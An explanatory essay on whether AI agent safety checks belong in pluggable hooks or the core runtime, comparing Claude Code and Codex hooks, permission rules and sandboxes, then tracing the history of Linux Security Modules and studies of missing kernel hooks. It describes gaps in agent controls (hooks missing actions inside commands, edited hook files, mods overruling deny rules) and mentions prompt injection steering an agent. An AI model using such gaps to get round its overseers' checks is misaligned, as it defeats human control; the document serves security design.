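# Should safety enforcement for AI agents live in pluggable hooks or in the core runtime?

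## How an AI agent acts and where a safety check can sit

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Agents edit source code, run commands on their users' computers and send messages. The people who operate them want to prevent some actions, such as deleting a home directory or publishing unfinished code. Written instructions help, but a model can fail to follow them, so vendors also put checks in the software around it.

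Those checks usually go either in hooks or in the core runtime. A hook is a fixed point where a program calls outside code and may act on the result. The core runtime is code that every action must pass through and that no add-on can replace. Linux developers faced much the same choice in 2001. Their solution, Linux Security Modules (LSM), put the hooks in the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, and the rules in separate modules.

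### The loop, the harness and the tool call

A language model on its own only produces text. The software that turns the text into action is called the harness. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* defines it as the scaffold that "manages context, tool use, prompts, state, and control flow". Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses for programming work.

To act, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. For example, a call might name Bash, the tool that runs terminal commands, and give `npm test` as the command. The harness reads the request, runs the command and adds the output to the conversation. According to Anthropic, the model repeats this cycle of calling tools and receiving results until the task is complete. Nothing the model writes affects the machine until the harness acts on it, so a safety check can run before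 then.

### "Run the tests, then commit"

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to test and commit code in a JavaScript project. Tests are small programs that show whether the code still works, and a commit saves a snapshot of the project in Git, the version-control system. This is among the least risky work an agent does. The model first calls the Bash tool to run `npm test`.

Before Claude Code runs a tool call, it fires a `PreToolUse` event for any hook that the user or an employer has registered. According to Anthropic's hooks reference, Claude Code compares the tool's name with the hook's matcher (here "Bash") and then, if the hook has a narrower condition, compares the command with that. A hook that guards against deletion, with the condition `rm *`, does not start for `npm test`. If a hook does start, the code behind it (the module) receives the tool's name and input as structured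 text. The module can be a short script, a web service, a tool on an outside server, a single prompt to a Claude model or, experimentally, a subagent that reads files before it answers. It can deny the call, make Claude Code ask the user, skip that question or rewrite the command. If it returns nothing, that does not count as approval, and the call goes on to the next check.

Claude Code next checks permission rules, which are patterns in a settings file, sorted into deny, ask and allow. It goes through them in that order and stops at the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. Anthropic's example configuration lets npm scripts and git commits run without asking and refuses commands beginning with `git push`, so both parts of the programmer's request would go through. If no rule matched, in the mode where Claude Code asks by default, the programmer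 would see the command `npm test`, a line stating that it requires approval, and a choice between yes, no and two ways of not being asked again. A denial from either a hook or a rule blocks the call, even if the other allows it.

Besides the rules, harness code that nobody configures also affects whether a command runs. If the model had sent both steps as one line, `npm test && git commit`, Claude Code would have split the line and required each part to qualify separately. It strips certain wrappers, such as a time limit, before looking for a match. It has a fixed list of read-only commands, including `ls` and `cat`, that it normally runs without asking. When it cannot fully parse a command, it asks the user. In auto mode, a classifier reviews actions instead of the user.

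Once the command starts, the harness can't check each action it takes. `npm test` runs whatever test script the project defines, and that script launches other programs, which open files and perhaps network connections. None of these actions comes back as a tool call, so neither the hook nor the rules check them. The remaining layer is the sandbox, a set of operating-system limits on the files, processes and network a program can reach. According to Anthropic's sandboxing guide of May 2026, a sandboxed command can by default write only to the current directory and its subdirectories, read most of the machine, and reach only approved internet domains. Every child process inherits these limits. If a test tries to change the user's shell configuration, the operating system refuses that one write, however the original command was worded.

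The tests pass, the output goes back to the model, and the model's second tool call is `git commit`. Claude Code puts the call through the same sequence and allows it because the command's text satisfies the example rules. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists the project's `.git` directory as read-only in Codex's default mode. A commit has to write to that directory, so Codex pauses for approval to run it outside the sandbox.

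### What the two products ship

| Layer | What reaches it | What it can refuse | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-tool hook | The tool's name and inputs, with some details of the session | A tool call, before it runs | `PreToolUse`, with five kinds of module | `PreToolUse`, with commands and, since August 2026, MCP tools |
| Permission rules | The tool's name and the text of the command or path | A tool call or a whole tool | Deny, ask and allow rules | An approval policy, plus rules on how a command begins |
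| The harness's own code | The parsed request and the session's mode | A tool call, or its running without a question | Fixed list of read-only commands; a classifier in auto mode | Known-safe commands; an optional reviewer agent for approval requests |
| Operating-system sandbox | File operations and network destinations of running programs | A single read, write or connection | The user switches it on | On in the default mode |

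MCP in the table stands for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of plugging outside services into agents.

The last row matters most in practice. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes limits that apply automatically in Codex's default permissions mode and cover both its own file operations and programs such as git, package managers and test runners. Claude Code users have to turn on the equivalent with the `/sandbox` command. A comparison of the two products' "built-in" protection should check which layer is running, since a layer that is off by default protects only users who turn it on.

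OpenAI requires more review of hooks. In the May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Hooks*, a user must review and trust each command hook that an administrator has not supplied. Codex records a hash, or fingerprint, of the exact definition the user trusted, and skips an edited hook until someone reviews it again. OpenAI also described the pre-tool hook as "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary", because Codex can often do equivalent work through another tool.

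The hook system has grown since then. Version 0.148.0, released on 17 August 2026, let hooks run in the background and call MCP tools directly (Vaughan, 2026, *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0*). Two more releases that month added hooks for interrupted turns and for results returned by MCP tools, and Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.150.0 & v0.151.0*, judged that these closed the last gaps in the architecture. That judgement is about the phases of an agent's turn. The May caveat was about actions, and having a hook event for every phase does not guarantee that hooks catch every action within it.

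Docker's agent, Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent and GitHub's Copilot command-line tool offer similar hooks. Hugging Face's *Context Course* presents the events before and after a tool call as a model common to several products.

### Checkpoint and policy

Debates about hooks often conflate where the checkpoint sits with who writes the policy. The checkpoint is the place where software holds an action for a decision, and the policy is the set of rules that determines the decision. In shipped products, hooks do not always enforce the user's policy, and built-in checks do not always enforce the vendor's.

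Claude Code's permission rules are a built-in checkpoint whose policy comes largely from users. Its list of read-only commands is also a built-in checkpoint, but the vendor sets the policy, although users can add a rule that makes Claude Code ask before running one of those commands. A hook can apply an employer's policy that users can't remove. Both Anthropic and OpenAI document a setting that allows only administrators' hooks to run, along with those from some plugins that administrators force on. Sandbox policy can also come from the vendor, users or administrators. OpenAI made `.git` read-only, while the permission profiles described in OpenAI's *Permissions*, a beta feature as of July 2026, let users and administrators write their own named policies for files and network destinations. The operating system enforces these policies.

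The two kinds of fault need different repairs. Moving the checkpoint from a hook into the harness won't improve a team's careless rules. If the harness never calls the hook for some kind of action, neither a better module nor a more responsible author will help.

### Two meanings of "core runtime"

"Build it into the core" is also ambiguous. The core might be the harness or the operating system beneath it, and controls in these two places cover different actions. The University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code describes two paths to the same files. Permission rules inside the Claude Code process apply to the first path, which Claude's built-in tools use to read and edit files. The operating system's sandbox applies to the second, which Bash and the programs it starts use. A control on one path does not automatically cover the other.

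The harness's permission rules apply to every tool, including Bash, file edits, web requests and MCP tools, except the one that ends a conversation. But the harness works from the text of a request, so it has limited control over what a command does. Anthropic warns that a rule on a Bash command covers the form the model usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". It recommends the sandbox for limits that must hold however a command is worded.

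Operating system controls reach deep into a command's execution but cover only some of the agent's actions. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and their child processes, while the permission system governs the built-in file tools. OpenAI notes that Codex's permission profiles govern local sandboxed commands, while connectors to other apps, MCP servers and browser use have separate controls. The operating system also has very little information about an action's purpose. A commit the programmer asked for and an unwanted change to the project's history both appear as writes to `.git`. Codex blocks both by default and relies on the approval step, which has access to the request, to distinguish them.

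Even within the harness, "core" is a matter of degree. Claude Code accepts mods, which are plugins whose functions run inside its own process. A mod that handles the relevant event returns its decision after the ordinary hooks have run. By default, a deny rule still blocks a call that the mod approves if the machine has managed settings or the session runs on a Team or Enterprise login. Otherwise, Anthropic states, the mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses. On an individual's laptop, the deny rule therefore falls short of the definition of core runtime given above, because an add-on that the user chose to install can overrule it, but it comes much closer on a managed company machine.

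### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a standard for judging such designs since 1972, when James P. Anderson described the reference monitor in a planning study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor is a checker that stands between programs and the resources they use. Anderson set three requirements. The system must invoke the monitor for every relevant action, which security engineers call complete mediation. Nobody must be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

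A hook runs every time only if the harness fires the event for every kind of action and somebody has registered a module. Tampering can also be a problem, because hook settings are often files on a machine where the agent edits files. To reduce this risk, Codex's default sandbox keeps a project's `.codex` directory read-only where one exists, and Claude Code includes `.claude` among its protected paths. A hook looks best on size, since a ten-line script is easy to read. But the script relies on the harness to call it and enforce its decision, so the code that has to be right includes the harness too.

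Permission rules do better on the first property, complete mediation, at least for tool calls, because the harness evaluates them without anyone installing a module. Only the sandbox comes close to complete mediation for what happens inside a command. It also resists tampering better, because it is enforced outside both the agent and the harness. It does badly on size, because the kernel that enforces a Linux sandbox has tens of millions of lines of code, and nobody has verified all of it.

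None of these layers is a reference monitor in Anderson's strict sense, and it would be unreasonable to expect one from a product whose vendor ships new versions every few days. The properties of a reference monitor are still useful for comparing the layers, because a change can improve one property without improving the others. Moving a check into the core, for example, may improve mediation without improving verifiability.

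### The short case for each design

Hooks let a team enforce rules that permission patterns and sandboxes cannot. Suppose the programmer's team forbids any commit unless the tests passed earlier in the same session. A permission pattern can't enforce this rule because the permitted commit and the forbidden one have the same text, and a sandbox can't because they write to the same place. A hook can enforce it by checking what happened earlier in the session. Codex gives its hooks the location of the session transcript where one exists, though it warns that the format may change. Anthropic suggests a similar hook that blocks a deployment command unless an approval file is present. The team can write its hook the same afternoon, without persuading a vendor to add the rule to the product. It also doesn't have to start over if it switches products. Agentic Software Engineering, an online guide,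 shows one deletion-blocking hook written for Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and finds the same pattern in all three, with different field names and response formats.

But someone has to write that module, install it on every machine and maintain it. The case for built-in checks is that they protect users who have never heard of hooks, and that removing them takes more than deleting a line from a settings file. Anthropic's own hooks reference recommends the permission system over hooks for a hard allow or deny, because the filter that decides whether a hook starts is best-effort. OpenAI argues more broadly that enforced limits mean the user does not have to rely on the agent's intentions. This matters most under prompt injection, where an attacker plants text in a web page or file that the agent will read, to steer the model. The sandbox applies the same restrictions to a command whether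 it results from the user's request or the attacker's text.

Built-in limits also demand less of people's attention. Anthropic and OpenAI both worry about approval fatigue, the tendency of people who click "approve" all day to stop reading what they approve. If routine commands can run inside a boundary without approval, people get fewer requests and may review the rest more carefully. Hooks can also reduce requests by approving calls automatically, but then the protection is only as good as the module that approves them.

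Docker has already moved one check from a pluggable hook towards the core runtime. Its agent used to offer `safer_shell`, a ready-made hook for vetting shell commands. Docker's *Hooks* now lists it as deprecated, because the runtime itself classifies every shell command as safe, destructive or unknown and applies the session's safety mode to the result. Docker supplied both versions, so the change was mainly in where the check runs. Configurations that name the old hook still work, but the hook now only labels calls and no longer returns a verdict on them.

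## Why Linux put security hooks in the kernel and left policy to modules

In 2001 the Linux kernel mainly used a built-in scheme called discretionary access control (DAC), in which a file's owner decides who else may read, write or run it. The administrator's account, root, can override most of these decisions. DAC does little against a hijacked program, because a program normally has all the access of the user who runs it. Researchers had spent thirty years on stricter schemes, including mandatory access control (MAC), in which an administrator sets rules that users and their programs can't change. They had not agreed on which scheme was best.

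### The 2001 kernel summit

In March 2001 the US National Security Agency (NSA) presented Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux) at a summit of kernel developers and argued that the mainstream kernel needed controls like SELinux's. SELinux was then a patch, a set of changes to the kernel's source code that its developers maintained separately. *Linux Security Modules*, a technical report by Smalley, Fraser and Vance in the kernel's documentation, lists five rival projects (RSBAC, Medusa, LIDS, DTE and SubDomain), each of which maintained its own patch.

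Linus Torvalds, who decides what enters the kernel, left the choice of security model open. He described a framework he would be willing to consider, with hooks to control operations on the kernel's objects and spare fields for storing security information. The security model would come from loadable kernel modules, which an administrator can add to a running kernel, as with device drivers. Wright, Cowan and colleagues give two reasons for this preference in *Linux Security Module Framework*: there were many competing projects, and Torvalds lacked expertise in sophisticated security policy. Crispin Cowan, whose company WireX started the LSM project, made the same case two years later in a message that Walsh (2003) quoted on the kernel mailing list. He wrote that LSM saved Torvalds from having to adopt one model as the Linux standard, because end users could choose for themselves.

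Torvalds set out three requirements by email, which Wright, Cowan and colleagues (2002), in *Linux Security Modules*, report. The framework had to be:

- truly generic, so that changing the security model only means loading a different module;
- "conceptually simple, minimally invasive, and efficient";
- able to hold the existing capabilities logic as an optional module. (Capabilities divide root's power into separate privileges, so that a program can have one without having them all.)

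Most of the security projects wanted only to refuse accesses that Linux would have allowed, but a few also wanted to grant accesses that Linux would have refused, and some wanted to remove the ordinary file permissions from the kernel and replace them. A few wanted features other than access control, such as auditing. Wright and colleagues judged that the kernel's developers would reject a framework with all of these features as too invasive, so they limited LSM to the core access control that the existing projects needed.

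### What a hook does

The LSM developers put their hooks between the system-call boundary, where a program's request enters the kernel, and the code close to the hardware. Checking at the boundary would have been easiest, because modules could already intercept requests there without any change to the kernel. But at that point the kernel has only a file's name and has not yet found the file, so the check may have to repeat work the kernel will do anyway, and the file behind the name can change before the kernel uses it. Close to the hardware, a check would lack the path name, because the kernel has discarded it by then.

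When a program opens a file, the kernel first looks up the file's inode, its internal record of the file. It then checks for errors and applies the ordinary permissions. Just before the kernel accesses the inode, the hook calls a function in the security module and passes it the objects involved. The function decides whether the program may open the file. If it returns an error, the kernel abandons the operation and passes the error back to the program.

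To decide, a module usually needs information about the process and the file that Linux doesn't record, such as a label marking the file as confidential. LSM therefore adds a security field to the kernel's records of processes, files, filesystems, network packets and several other objects. The field is an untyped pointer, and the framework never interprets the data it points to. The module has to allocate that data, prevent two processors from changing it at once, and free it afterwards. It must also handle objects that existed before it started. Wright and colleagues say it can ignore them, label them all when it starts, or label each one on first use.

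### Creating a directory

The 2002 paper works through `vfs_mkdir`, the kernel function that creates a directory. With the LSM patch applied, it runs as follows.

1. The kernel locks the parent directory and calls an existing function, `may_create`, to check whether the user may create something there. If not, it stops.
2. It checks that the filesystem supports creating directories, and discards any permission bits that don't apply.
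3. It calls the first hook, `mkdir`, with the parent directory, the entry for the new directory and the requested permissions. If the module returns an error, the kernel skips the creation and reports that error.
4. The filesystem creates the directory.
5. The kernel releases the lock and, if everything worked, calls the second hook, `post_mkdir`. The module can now label the new directory, but it can't change the outcome.

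LSM also has a hook in the kernel's general permission function, but that hook does not receive the type of operation or the name and permissions of the new object. A module using only that hook could not enforce a rule specific to directories.

LSM's developers could have let modules wrap the filesystem's own `mkdir` operation, which would have given some of the same control but also let modules do much more than control access. Some kernel modules carry licences other than the kernel's open-source one, and Wright and colleagues expected political trouble if LSM let those modules do so much. A hook that only returns yes or no was easier to get accepted.

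Agent harnesses have a similar pair of hooks around a tool call. But a harness module works from the text of a request, while an LSM module gets the kernel's own record of the directory.

### Hooks that refuse and hooks that grant

In the directory example, the kernel doesn't call the module if `may_create` has already refused. Most of LSM works this way. A module can refuse an operation that the kernel is about to allow, but the kernel usually doesn't call the module when it is about to refuse one itself. Wright and colleagues called such hooks restrictive and wrote that a module "can really only say 'no'". The alternative was authoritative hooks, which could overrule the kernel in either direction but would have needed a call to the module at each of the many places where the kernel returns early on an error.

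Supporting capabilities required an exception. A capability lets a program do something that ordinary permissions would deny, so a module that implements capabilities must be able to grant access too. The kernel already checked capabilities by calling `capable()` in more than 500 places. LSM turned that function into a wrapper around a hook. LSM therefore has a small set of hooks that can grant access, only in places where the kernel already checked capabilities.

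Restrictive hooks limit the damage a bad module can do. If the module wrongly approves a request, the ordinary permissions still apply. Permissive hooks don't limit damage this way, and neither do Claude Code's mods on an individual's laptop.

### Fixed checkpoints, replaceable policy

LSM combined the two designs from the start. The hooks are in the kernel's source code, and a module can't move them or add new ones. The ordinary file permissions also stayed in the kernel. With no module loaded, the hooks called default functions that enforced the traditional rules about root. Modules could replace only the policy beyond that.

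The developers considered moving every access decision into a default module, which would have made authoritative hooks much easier to provide. They held back because Linux's access checks were mixed with error handling and other logic, and pulling them out would "almost certainly entail security bugs". They left open the possibility of returning to the idea once LSM was established.

This division kept the slowdown small for people who wanted no extra security. In the 2002 tests, a four-processor machine took 92 seconds to compile the kernel with or without LSM. A web server handled 5 to 7% fewer connections per second, and the developers traced most of that loss to one group of network hooks. Adding SELinux brought the loss to about 16% on one processor and 21% on two, so most of the slowdown affected only people who chose a demanding policy.

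Writing a policy could also be easy. Kroah-Hartman, in *Using the Kernel Security Module Interface*, built a module that stops new programs from running with root's group ID unless a particular USB device is plugged in. The interface then had 88 functions, and the module needed only one of them to make that decision. He warned readers not to use it in production, because it did not cover programs already running as root and probably missed other ways around the check.

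The first part of LSM appeared in development kernel 2.5.29 in 2002, and the framework reached the mainstream kernel in December 2003.

### The objections of grsecurity and RSBAC

Two established security projects refused to use the Linux Security Modules framework. grsecurity was a large patch that combined access control with other defences, including PaX, which protects programs' memory. RSBAC, led by Amon Ott, was an access-control framework with its own set of hooks.

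grsecurity's developer argued that LSM suited the few systems that already supported it, with little research into what others would need. LSM covered only access control, so grsecurity would still have had to patch the kernel for its other features, and users would have gained nothing from the port. The page also warned that the hooks would give the writers of rootkits (hidden malicious software) convenient places to attach their code. It called LSM "simply a ploy to get SELinux into the kernel".

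Ott had tried porting RSBAC to LSM. On a test version of kernel 2.6.0, RSBAC could use LSM hooks for 32 of its decision points but needed its own for the other 95. LSM therefore supplied about a quarter of what RSBAC required, so "truly generic" was an overstatement in 2003. These figures measure LSM against one project's design and don't show what share of dangerous actions went unchecked.

Ott had eight further complaints, including that the hooks exposed the kernel's internal data structures to modules. Those structures change between versions, and a one-character mistake in handling them can destabilise the machine. Another was that the first module loaded decided whether requests reached any other module. Ott's page also recalled that developers from LIDS, Medusa, SGI and RSBAC had designed a common framework in 2000, which was abandoned for lack of momentum. Ott thought LSM's major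 fault was accepting Torvalds's idea of what hooks should look like "regardless of known security principles".

LSM's maintainers conceded that not all of grsecurity could move to LSM. Wright (2003) replied on the kernel list that PaX would not port, but that grsecurity's access controls "would port nicely". When another developer observed that some parts were impossible to port because LSM had no hooks where they needed them, Wright agreed that this explained the lack of motivation to move the rest. *The future for grsecurity*, on the kernel news site LWN, presents the refusal to put grsecurity's role-based access control into an LSM as a perfect example of unwillingness to work with kernel developers.

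In February 2005, *Thoughts on the "No Linux Security Modules framework" old claims* (Hernández García-Hierro, 2005) answered RSBAC's objections to LSM point by point. Hernández García-Hierro wrote that LSM had gained many hooks since Ott's count and that developers could easily add more. He blamed module authors for crashes caused by mishandled data structures, and he thought replacing the ordinary permissions was a bad idea anyway. He agreed that running several modules together still needed work.

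Ott accepted that LSM was more complete by then, but maintained that its design was wrong. In RSBAC, every request went to one central decision function, which Ott identified with the reference monitor. LSM's hooks were independent and spread across the kernel, so a module's author had to inspect each kernel version to be sure of catching every relevant event in it. This objection applies best to agents, because their harnesses also fire hooks at many separate points. A single function that every action must pass through is at least easier to inspect than scattered hooks.

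In the same discussion, Valdis Kletnieks pointed out a drawback of restrictive hooks, which is that many auditing policies require a record of every refusal. If the ordinary permissions check refuses first, the kernel never calls the module, so the module can't record the attempt. Casey Schaufler, who later wrote the security module Smack, recalled that the NSA had advised running the mandatory check first during a formal security evaluation, partly for this reason. He still favoured authoritative hooks. Stephen Smalley of the NSA replied that Linux handled auditing in a separate framework, which could record the final result of each system call. Linux thus met the auditing need with a second built-in mechanism and left LSM's hooks unchanged.

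### Should SELinux simply be built in?

For several years SELinux was the only significant module in the official kernel source, which gave some support to the suspicion that LSM existed for SELinux's benefit. LWN's *Time to remove LSM?* (2005) found no broad push to remove the framework, but warned that it would look like "useless baggage" if no alternative to SELinux was added to the kernel.

The next spring, LSM developer James Morris proposed removing LSM. In *Time to remove LSM*, Morris (2006) submitted a patch scheduling the removal for June 2006, arguing that the kernel was carrying a general framework for one real user. Two days after the date on that patch, Morris added that LSM had proved a bad interface because its semantics were too weak, developers were designing their code around whatever fitted LSM easily, and several proprietary modules were abusing it. That April, Ott updated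 the RSBAC page to report that LSM seemed about to be removed, but it stayed in the kernel.

The argument peaked on 1 October 2007, during discussion of the third version of Smack, Schaufler's simpler alternative to SELinux. Morris objected that merging Smack would commit the kernel to LSM, which developers could still remove while SELinux was its only user in the official source. Torvalds (2007) flatly rejected the objection, writing that "The whole and only point of LSM was to get away from that", where "that" meant security developers each insisting that only their own version was correct.

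Smalley asked why security should be pluggable when Torvalds had opposed pluggable schedulers, which share out processor time. Torvalds answered that developers can test schedulers objectively by measuring performance, while arguments about security never seemed to involve real numbers. On this reasoning, a framework makes sense because nobody can show which security policy is best, and the case for it is weaker wherever somebody can. Smalley worried that pluggability would encourage people to write their own modules instead of working towards a common, balanced architecture (quoted in Tso, 2007).

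Torvalds prevailed, and Smack, AppArmor and TOMOYO are now alternatives to SELinux within the same framework. In mid-2009, grsecurity added a note to its page welcoming the arrival of new modules in the mainline kernel.

### Who may load a module

That same October, Torvalds merged a patch by Morris that kept LSM but stopped administrators from loading security modules into a running kernel. From version 2.6.24, security modules had to be compiled into the kernel. Morris argued in the patch's message, *security: Convert LSM into a static interface*, that security modules could not be unloaded safely. He wrote that only modules outside the official source used the loading interface, and that those were often "binary-only, illegal, abusive of the API and dangerous".

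A user named Thomas Fricaccia complained that this closed LSM to outside developers. Van de Ven (2007) disagreed because anyone could still compile any security module into their own kernel. Torvalds was less committed than he had been in the argument over SELinux. He saw the point that a real security model should be compiled in, but offered to undo the patch if people came forward with genuine uses for loadable security modules.

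Some did. Andreas Gruenbacher called the patch "a step in the wrong direction" in his first reply. He noted that it removed loading as well as unloading, and argued that removing loading gained little (Gruenbacher, 2007). Most security modules do nothing until an administrator loads a policy into them, so a system that can safely run without the policy until then can also run without the module. Jan Engelhardt offered MultiAdmin, a module that gives a machine several administrators with separate identities, so that a professor could manage students' accounts without full root powers. Morris conceded that MultiAdmin appeared to be a case for reverting the patch under Torvalds's criteria. Schaufler preferred loadable modules but had made sure that Smack worked either way.

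Edge (2007) reviewed these cases in *LSM*, published by LWN on 24 October. MultiAdmin used the loading interface, but it wasn't clear that it needed to, since a compiled-in module could have had an on-off switch. Unloading mostly helped developers, who otherwise had to reboot to test each change. Van de Ven had by then posted a compromise letting whoever compiled the kernel choose between the two arrangements, and Edge saw a consensus forming around it. But the static version was already in the first 2.6.24 test release, and it lasted. In September 2024, a developer to whom Moore (2024) replied still named 2.6.23 as the last version to officially support loadable security modules.

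Security policy was still replaceable, but the choice of modules passed from anyone with root access to whoever builds the kernel. For most users, that is a Linux distributor such as Red Hat or Ubuntu.

### TOMOYO in 2024

Tetsuo Handa, who wrote that message, maintains TOMOYO, a mandatory access-control module in the official kernel source. Some Linux distributors leave TOMOYO out of the kernels they ship, so Handa had been supplying their users with AKARI, a loadable version kept outside the official source. Handa (2024) explained that this became harder when the LSM framework switched to static calls. Handa therefore changed TOMOYO so that distributors could build most of it as a loadable module, and Torvalds merged the change for kernel 6.12.

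Corbet (2024), in *The rest of the 6.12 merge window*, called the move "a bit of a surprising change" because the maintainers had resisted loadable security modules for years. It also gave TOMOYO a route to internal kernel functions that loadable modules can't normally use. Handa described this route as a temporary hack to escape a circular problem: kernel developers won't open a function to loadable modules unless official code uses it, but without those functions Handa couldn't show that a loadable security module worked.

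Handa had practical reasons. In the commit message, Handa wrote that distributors don't want to enlarge their kernels with modules most users leave off, and worried about who would support the code if a distributor could not. In *TOMOYO's pull request for v6.12*, Handa described customers on Red Hat's system who couldn't realistically rebuild its kernel, because they would then have to prove to Red Hat that any fault they reported was also in the original kernel.

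Paul Moore, who maintains the LSM framework, opposed the change on 2 October. He wrote that TOMOYO would now manage its own connections to the hooks, overriding the framework that was supposed to manage them for every module. He gave the other maintainers until Friday to object to reversing the change. John Johansen of Ubuntu called it the wrong approach and added that Ubuntu would have to disable TOMOYO because of it (Johansen, 2024). Serge Hallyn at first found the code acceptable because it affected nobody who left the new option off, but he worried about Handa's stated plan to open up more functions later.

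Kees Cook (2024) made the fullest case against Handa's patch. Handa had never posted it to a mailing list, it had skipped the usual integration testing, and its code was six days old when the merge period began. Cook read this as a deliberate attempt to bypass Linux's consensus process. The patch also weakened the protection of the hook tables for every security module. Developers had worked to make these tables unchangeable once the system is running, because attackers who corrupt kernel memory often target the security modules first.

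Torvalds (2024) had little interest in TOMOYO and offered to revert the change if that was the consensus. Handa objected that Ubuntu, Debian and openSUSE all enabled the module, and joked about reverting the change once Moore had removed loadable modules from the kernel altogether. Moore wrote a patch to revert it, citing "little to no support" for the approach apart from Handa's. Moore sent the patch to Torvalds on 4 October, reporting "near unanimous agreement", and a later note in Corbet's article confirms the reversal.

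Much of the case against Handa concerned procedure, so the outcome is weaker evidence about whether loading a security module can ever be safe. Handa's customers still had no supported way to add TOMOYO to a kernel whose supplier had left it out. Cook suggested asking Red Hat again, almost 13 years after it first declined. Moore had already explained that modules in the official source came first. Moore did not intend to make life difficult for modules outside it, but would accept that result if it came from decisions that benefited the modules inside.

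### What is pluggable today

A Linux security module must now be compiled into the kernel. The kernel keeps a list of functions for each hook and calls them in the order specified by the build setting `CONFIG_LSM`, with capabilities always first. Boot command-line options select which compiled-in modules to enable. According to Smalley and colleagues, the framework offers no way to remove a module's hooks once the module has registered them. SELinux long had its own way to disable itself at runtime, but its developers have removed it.

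AppArmor's *Where Do LSMs Fit?* describes the usual arrangement as one major module, such as AppArmor or SELinux, alongside several smaller ones with narrower purposes. An operation goes ahead only if all of them allow it.

The rules inside a module are easier to change than the module itself. An administrator can load a new AppArmor profile or SELinux policy without rebuilding the kernel, so a site can have its own policy even though it didn't choose the code that interprets it. BPF LSM is a compiled-in module that lets an administrator add new decision code, not just new rules, by attaching small programs to the hooks. Moore cited it in the TOMOYO dispute as an exception that the nature of BPF made necessary, and did not want another.

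## Where the hooks go and which actions they miss

A security module can check an operation only if the kernel calls a hook for it. Without that call, the module can't apply its policy to the operation or detect that it happened. Hooks in an agent harness have the same limit, so in both cases coverage depends on which operations have hooks. Researchers began testing the coverage of Linux's hooks in 2002, before LSM had reached the mainline kernel.

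### Two ways to find a missing hook

LSM's designers put the hooks deeper than the system-call boundary, so the hooks don't sit at a single point that every request crosses. Any function inside the kernel might read or change a file's internal record. In *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* (2002), Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang thought it impractical to verify such hooks by hand, so they built tools to do it.

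Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, searched the Linux kernel's source code for places where the kernel works on an object, such as a file, that no hook has authorised. They used CQUAL, an existing program that checks code without running it. CQUAL lets researchers add qualifiers to the types of variables, then finds code that breaks the rules for those qualifiers. Linux was too large to annotate by hand, so they automated the labelling with the compiler GCC. They found some potential holes and showed that one was exploitable. Later kernels included a fix.

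Reading the source code covers paths that a test might never exercise, but it raises false alarms because it also covers paths that no running kernel would take. It is also a poor way to work out which permission an operation should require. To work that out, Edwards and colleagues watched a running kernel. They assumed that most hooks were already in the right place, so if the kernel checked permission before an operation one time but not another, there was probably a mistake.

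They modified GCC to insert a logging call before each access to the kernel's main data structures, and wrote an LSM module that logged each permission check. They ran a varied workload on Linux 2.4.16 of benchmarks, a vulnerability scanner, a kernel compilation, ordinary use and their own test programs. They then compared the logged accesses with the permission checks within each system call.

This produced four anomalies:

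- The kernel checked a process that changed its group memberships through the current system call, but not through an older 16-bit version that Linux kept for compatibility. Most of the 16-bit calls convert their arguments and hand them to the current version, which has the hook. This one did the work itself.
- A process can ask for a signal when there is activity on a file. The kernel checked one way of changing which process receives the signal, but not others.
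- It also failed to check one way of changing which signal the process receives.
- The kernel checks permission again at each read, in case the policy has changed since the program opened the file. It didn't do so for files that a program had mapped into its memory, because those reads bypass the usual system call.

LSM's developers patched the first three. They solved the last without changing the hooks, by deciding that programs must not map a file into memory if the file needs a check at every read.

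The runtime method can find gaps only in code that runs. LMBench, one of the benchmarks, exercised about 20% of the kernel's code, and the researchers had analysed only the filesystem in detail.

### Letting a program place the hooks

Three years later, Ganapathy, Jaeger and Jha (2005), in *Automatic Placement of Authorization Hooks in the Linux Security Modules Framework*, tried to avoid such mistakes by automating the placement. Their tool, TAHOE, takes a security module's source code and a kernel without hooks. It works out which operations each module function authorises and which operations each kernel function performs, then matches the two.

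TAHOE recognises operations using idioms, which are short descriptions of the code that performs them. For example, when Linux removes a directory, it sets a size field to zero and lowers a count of links. If TAHOE finds both steps in a function, it infers that the function removes directories and needs the corresponding hook. It took the researchers a week to write roughly 100 idioms for files and network sockets.

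TAHOE's hook placements were compared with SELinux's hand-placed hooks in Linux 2.4.21, which were assumed to be correct after years of checking. For the 26 file hooks analysed, which SELinux's developers had placed at 40 locations, TAHOE missed four placements and added an unneeded hook at 13 locations. For 12 socket hooks at 12 locations, it missed none and added four unneeded ones. An extra hook might refuse a legitimate request, while a missing one leaves a security gap. Three of the four misses involved the hook for signal ownership, the setting behind one of the 2002 anomalies. TAHOE could not classify that hook because the hook only records information for later use and checks nothing.

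Ganapathy and colleagues argue that writing idioms takes less work than placing hooks manually, since developers can reuse idioms for any security module and rarely need to change them. That seems fair, but the tool replaces a list of hook points with a list of idioms, and an operation that nobody has described still gets no hook.

### PeX and the meaning of "missing"

By 2018 the kernel had grown to 15.8 million lines of code, with 190 LSM hooks. In *PeX*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2019) used a tool of the same name to search version 4.18.5 for faulty permission checks of all three kinds that Linux uses: ordinary file permissions, capabilities and LSM hooks. The tool starts with known checks and infers which functions they guard, then traces the paths from a user's request to each function and reports any path that lacks the check.

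The paths are hard to trace because the kernel often calls functions through pointers, whose targets depend, for example, on which filesystem is in use. PeX resolved 92% of the roughly 115,000 such calls, so it could have missed errors on paths through the rest.

PeX produced about 2,000 groups of warnings. The researchers lacked a kernel developer's knowledge of which functions were sensitive, so they reported only 36 errors, and the kernel's developers confirmed 14. Twenty of the reports concerned LSM hooks. The developers confirmed seven of those, which identified five missing hooks and two redundant ones sixteen years after LSM first appeared in a development kernel.

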